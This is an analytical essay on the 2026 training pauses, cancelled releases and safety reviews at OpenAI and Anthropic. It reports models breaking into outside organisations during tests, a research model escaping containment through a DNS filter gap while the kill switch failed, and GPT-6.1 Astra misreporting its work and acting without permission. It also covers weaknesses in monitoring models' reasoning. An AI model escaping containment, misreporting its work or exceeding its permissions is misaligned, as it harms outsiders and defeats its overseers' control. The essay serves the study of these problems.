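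On the other hand, the listing makes short delays easier for Anthropic, because it raised $81 billion and public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. The company already had $132 billion, and the $0.9 billion cost of a six-week delay is about 0.4% of the total. Anthropic could repeat that delay many times before it ran short of cash, provided that its revenue kept growing in between. It cannot afford several years of slow growth, because the compute payments it has contracted to make will soon exceed its present revenue.

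Anthropic's first major decision after the listing supports the more favourable view of short delays. On 30 November it announced its six-week delay in early training. Amodei called the company's delays in launching models "costly" (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This does not prove that investors liked the delay, because Amodei's announcement also called for rules that would slow down Anthropic's rivals, and other news may have moved the price.

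It is also easier to delay a release while the share price is rising. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that the test is whether the people who can pause a release keep that authority after Anthropic misses a revenue target. Anthropic had been a listed company for 11 days when it announced the delay, and it had not yet had a revenue target that it could miss.

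## The pauses and held-back models of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly slowed parts of their own work in the four months before Anthropic's six-week delay. The slowdowns began in July 2026, after OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's database. Since then the two companies have stopped some training runs, withheld some models and added new steps before training and release. Each decision has a date and a stated reason, so it can be compared with what the four explanations predict. But the record covers only about half a dozen cases, and most of the details come from the companies themselves.

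### OpenAI's two training pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it attributed the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI used the time to strengthen the closed environments where it trains models, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring.

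Some work stopped for longer. After the break-in, OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. According to Help Net Security, the company then assessed these jobs one by one, and a significant number were still waiting for more secure environments in mid-August. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work in the move. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until smaller runs had tested the safeguards and provided "more evidence of alignment". The condition included no numerical threshold, so only OpenAI could decide when it had enough evidence.

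A month later, containment failed again. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in its filter for DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. The model used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot, and OpenAI's kill switch did not work. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October.

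OpenAI now trains frontier models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The September escape shows that two weeks of repairs in August had left at least one gap, but it is unclear whether four weeks would have been enough.

OpenAI kept selling models during both pauses. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days after the second pause began. Models on sale have already finished training, so pausing a training run reduces revenue only later, when the next model is late.

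### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model less than a month old. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model had become less honest with users about what it had and had not done. She said it had also become worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe (quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused that month.

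OpenAI kept the base model and planned to give it further reinforcement learning. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. Customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so OpenAI lost only whatever extra sales the upgrade would have brought.

The decision is weak evidence that OpenAI will give up revenue for safety. Sam Altman described it as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A programmer does not want an assistant that claims to have run tests it skipped. A model that customers liked but that put outsiders at risk would be a harder case for OpenAI.

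Jain's explanation compares the model with its predecessor rather than with a fixed limit. Suppose GPT-6 Astra misled users in 2% of test tasks and GPT-6.1 Astra did so in 3%. The new model would fail the comparison, but it would have passed if the old one had misled users in 4%. A rule that no model may be worse than the last would prevent gradual drift like that before the Challenger accident, as long as the tests stayed the same, but it would not establish that the first model in the series was safe enough.

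### Safety cases and stage reviews

On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases, the structured arguments it wants before it continues a frontier training run. The technical part covers the model's alignment, its training tasks and the systems that grade them, containment, and monitoring. For example, staff should review training data for tasks that reward cheating, and check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

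In the operational part, staff imagine how a run might go wrong and write down their objections before it starts. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve the run. OpenAI should also be able to pause it or return to an earlier version of the model. After an incident, the company should look for the cause and publish what it finds.

Thezvi thought these guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully followed them, but doubted they would be enough for much more capable systems. He wanted approval from people at more levels of the company, including the board and technical staff. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempted escape as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This matters for any company that adjusts its safety effort after incidents. If a model tries to escape 100 times and safeguards stop 99 attempts, a company that counts only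 successful escapes will record one incident. Better safeguards could reduce that count to zero even as the model became more inclined to escape.

In November, OpenAI explained how these safeguards fit with its review before each stage of a model's life. OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment during training, so it relies more on containment and monitoring at that stage. Once staff or customers can use the model for practical work, alignment and controls on the whole system become more important. OpenAI acknowledged that the requirements slow its releases.

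Safety cases and stage reviews require evidence instead of a fixed waiting period, so a dangerous model should wait longer than a harmless one. But the wait also depends on how much evidence the reviewers want. One reviewer could ask for one clean round of tests and another for five, and both would be following the guidelines.

### Anthropic's partial pause

Anthropic disclosed its own pause in the week of 31 August. A month earlier it had announced that Claude had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If each case involved a single run and the runs were similar, the rate was one break-in per 47,000 runs, and a batch of 5,000 runs would have had a 90% chance of containing none.

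Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own cybersecurity tests. It also stopped reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports. The company told Axios that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments. It had resumed most of this training by the time of the announcement, but some high-risk environments remained off until staff could review them manually or update the monitoring tools.

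The pause was a change of position for Anthropic, which had previously argued that growing capabilities created no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. The incidents seem to have shown that a test environment could fail even when the company had not judged a model too capable to train.

Other changes had begun before the incidents. Starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before it could return to its old work. This requirement is closer to a fixed standard than a pause of "several weeks" is, although outsiders can't judge how demanding it was without knowing the criteria.

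### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that he was convinced partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face break-in had also convinced him by showing what a group of badly aligned AI agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

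Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His argument contains some of the inputs for calculating whether a delay is worth its cost, but no probability. If the damage were $300 billion, a six-week delay costing $0.9 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that damage by 0.3 percentage points. Nobody knows whether six weeks of safety work can do that. An extra year or two would cost far more, and Amodei expected that developers would not lose ground to rivals if they coordinated the slowdown.

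Amodei proposed three steps in his essay: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination between developers in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments. At that point, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. The release was consistent with the essay, because Amodei had said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

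### The delay of 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds an outline for legislation and describes further steps by Anthropic. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

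Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mainly from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. For comparison, the outside count that Anthropic disputed as too low had put its safety staff at 119. The company has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

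The training delay was one of several limits. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards and restricted internal use of another while testing continued. The 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps develop its successors is meant to give researchers time to examine the model.

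Smaller research projects continue during the delay, and Anthropic can keep improving existing models with reinforcement learning. A delay that applies only to pretraining could therefore push the company towards more reinforcement learning, as Kaplan feared a limit on perplexity would. Anthropic reduced that risk by moving some reinforcement learning staff to safety work.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how long the delay is. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. A move from November to January could be a delay of anywhere from 32 days (30 November to 1 January) to 91 days (1 November to 31 January). Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had recently delayed pretraining a frontier model by "more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches,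 a critic, believes that Anthropic did delay something.

### Developers that kept going

Meta had an incident of the same kind and reacted differently. On 5 August it disclosed that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test conducted by the security firm Irregular, and blamed a misconfiguration that let the model reach the internet. A misconfigured outside test had also caused one of Anthropic's three incidents, and Anthropic paused outside tests and some training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes Meta as speeding up while OpenAI held back.

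Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies in May. The company did so only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. The model had guessed a password in one case and found login details in public files in the other two. Google kept releasing models, including Gemini 4 Neon in November.

AI leaders who supported slowing down in general did not necessarily slow down their own companies. Elon Musk replied to Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Musk's company xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its computing infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

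### Whether incidents came first

| Decision | What stopped | Length | Stated reason | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's possible "Critical" ability | Secure environments; more evidence of alignment for the largest run |
| Anthropic, announced in the week of 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning; cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Its own July incidents | Manual review or better monitoring |
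| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | A model reached the internet | Tighter containment, as described afterwards |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent | More deception; acting without permission | None; OpenAI planned a new version |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of safety | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
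| Anthropic, 30 November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | Time to examine the model | The end of the 14 days |

The first three decisions fit well with companies responding to incidents. In each case a model had acted outside its limits, and the company gave this as its reason for stopping. The timing alone would be weak evidence, because incidents had become so common. KTVU's list and the 20 September escape together give six dates between 21 July and 28 September on which an incident happened or came to light. On a random day in that period, there was a 57% chance that at least one of those dates fell within the previous two weeks.

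OpenAI gave a second reason for its August pause, the threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*. The order of events slightly favours the break-in as the main cause. The company's wording suggests that the two-week pause was over by 18 August and so had begun by 4 August. OpenAI determined only on 7 August that Astra might have critical cybersecurity abilities. It may have had weaker evidence about Astra when the pause began, so the threshold could still have contributed.

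GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled in response to test results, not an escape, and it would have been cancelled at the same time under a policy of releasing only models that pass. But the cancellation came eight days after the second containment failure, and reviewers may judge the same test scores more harshly after such an event.

Anthropic's November delay is the most interesting case for this explanation, because Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it. The delay may still have been a response to a rival's incident, even if nothing had gone wrong at Anthropic. In September he had named the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and urged every frontier developer to act as if its own models had been responsible.

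Anthropic had also taken precautions before the July incidents. It began moving engineers to security in April, and Amodei later wrote that it had held Mythos back from February to June, probably losing "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. This delay of about four months was longer than any of the completed pauses that followed the break-in. Anthropic held Mythos back because of what the model could do in tests, which counts against the idea that developers slow down only after harm to outsiders.

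### Whether rivals followed one another

Anthropic announced its pause about two weeks after OpenAI announced one. It had stopped the training after its own incidents in July, perhaps before it knew what OpenAI was doing, so it may have copied the announcement rather than the pause itself. Companies usually do not publicise changes to internal training, and admitting to a pause is easier once a rival has done so.

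The clearest imitation was Altman's promise to match Anthropic's offer to outside evaluators. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, both companies later gave less access than they had promised because they wanted to protect their intellectual property. Giving outsiders access to a company's systems takes months and has real drawbacks, so it is much harder than matching a rival's public promise.

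Amodei thinks competition for staff helps good practices spread. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do so, these companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This could plausibly raise standards at other companies, but it works best for practices that candidates can see. Thezvi adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic might exaggerate how much a safety practice mattered to them.

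Release dates show less sign of mutual restraint. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic respond by holding back its strongest models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI or another developer caught up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, a leader may hold back in this way. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight days before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

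An explicit agreement to wait might have broken competition law. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed at a staff meeting a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. No joint pause followed that autumn, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

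### Where the lengths came from

Neither company appears to have published a calculation behind any of these lengths. Most are round numbers of weeks or months: two weeks, six weeks, 14 days, and the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed as a legal waiting period. The exception is OpenAI's 11-day pause, which probably ended when engineers had made the repairs.

OpenAI described its August pause as two weeks, but it may not have chosen that length in advance. It would probably have said the same if the repairs had been ready after 13 or 15 days. Anthropic did set its 14-day wait in advance, since the wait applies to future models whose dangers nobody can know yet. Amodei calls it an experiment. It will last 14 days whether a model looks harmless after three days or researchers still don't understand it after 13, unless Anthropic extends it.

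The formula for the best release date also works for a delay before training if safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate. With the earlier round figures (a $100 billion harm, $0.1 billion a week in costs and a *k* of 0.2), the best wait is 11 days if the initial probability of harm is about 0.7%, two weeks if it is 0.75%, and six weeks if it is 1.7%. No existing evidence could distinguish between these probabilities, so a developer could have used the formula to support any of the three lengths.

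Amodei judged the six-week delay by how much lead time it would use up, which is closer to reasoning about peers than about the cost of capital. He called the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, WPXI reports. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between 12% and 23% of the lead over Chinese developers.

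METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that applies to the delayed work, a six-week delay in late 2026 holds back about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in late 2025. As development accelerates, developers would therefore give up more progress by waiting a fixed period, but the danger the wait is meant to address would also arrive sooner.

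OpenAI said its precautions brought significant costs and delays to its research, and Amodei wrote of costly delays. Neither company gave a figure for the cost or compared it with the harm the precautions might prevent. Most of the pauses affected training and research, while the companies kept releasing their main products. They may have been protecting their revenue, but a simpler explanation is that the incidents happened during training and testing, so the repairs were needed there.

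OpenAI's caution may have cost it less because it was short of compute. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity. A developer that cannot serve all its existing customers loses less by postponing an even more attractive model. It is hard to judge the cost of Anthropic's delay from its share price. The shares rose on 30 November, but MSCI was adding them to its indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced funds that follow those indexes to buy.

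### What employees have said

Employees see internal tests and decisions that outsiders cannot, so their views are useful evidence. After the summer's incidents, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's Amodei and Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours.

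Some people in the industry thought the letter had caused the training pauses. This seems doubtful for the earliest ones, since the incidents gave both companies an urgent reason to stop. The anonymous commentator Roon, who many believe works at OpenAI, called the pauses a possible success for the letter but asked companies to act "proactively" next time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the changes were a good first step. He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify instead of ad hoc decisions, and thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

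OpenAI's later measures partly address this criticism, because safety cases and stage reviews are meant to apply before anything has gone wrong. But the company introduced them after the July break-in, and whether they prevent incidents can only be tested when a review stops a run that has not yet caused one. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is close to such a case, since OpenAI found the problems in internal tests.

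In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote on 6 September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

Pachocki's main technical concern was that OpenAI was becoming less able to monitor its models by reading the reasoning they write before they act. He gave three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise. They are getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing any. He expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. The length of a delay would then depend on a research problem that may not have a quick solution.

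Pachocki also explained why OpenAI continues. It directs its research towards AI that can improve itself because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Yet he does not think researchers as a group should greatly accelerate this work. Fudenberg and Koh's model can produce this situation, in which each firm races because it expects the other to, although both would be better off at a slower pace. Pachocki's second reason to continue was that powerful, well-aligned AI is needed to defend against dangerous AI, but he warned that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

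Other employees have gone further than their leaders. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and his public post about it helped bring safety concerns to a wide audience, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than adding a signature, so it is a stronger sign that someone is worried, but it is not much evidence of how dangerous the models are. Parekh reported in November that unnamed insiders at both companies feared what their unreleased models could do, and their fears are not much evidence of the danger either. People who are content with their employer's safety work also have less reason to contact a reporter.

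Anthropic has responded to calls for a stronger response by saying it wants a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. Thezvi complained that Amodei had not explained why he believed companies could build it safely, or how Anthropic would notice if it were wrong.

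### Who benefits from a slowdown

Several critics think that calls for slowing down mainly serve the companies making them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The investor David Sacks instead objected to regulation, saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the US offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

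Regulation can help a leading company in two ways. If every developer has to stop at the same level of capability, whoever is ahead in sales and reputation may keep that position. Regulation can also add fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits, evaluators and secure computing clusters cost $100 million a year, that would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% for a company with $500 million in revenue.

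This argument explains proposals that bind everyone better than it explains a delay that binds only Anthropic. A company that holds back its next model while its rivals continue gives them time to catch up. It may still improve its reputation with customers, recruits and lawmakers, and a six-week delay would hurt Anthropic less than most companies. A company's stated reason for a rule can also be sound even if the company would profit from it. Outsiders can check whether the rule would also bind the company that proposed it. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to Anthropic, and is at least four times as long as the wait the company has adopted on its own.

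Governments have so far left most of these decisions to the companies. President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Florida's attorney general, by contrast, asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing ChatGPT further until a third party had approved its safeguards. OpenAI responded that it was open to working with states on industry-wide rules. Such rules would also remove one legal obstacle to slowing down together, because companies that comply with the same law do not need an agreement with one another.
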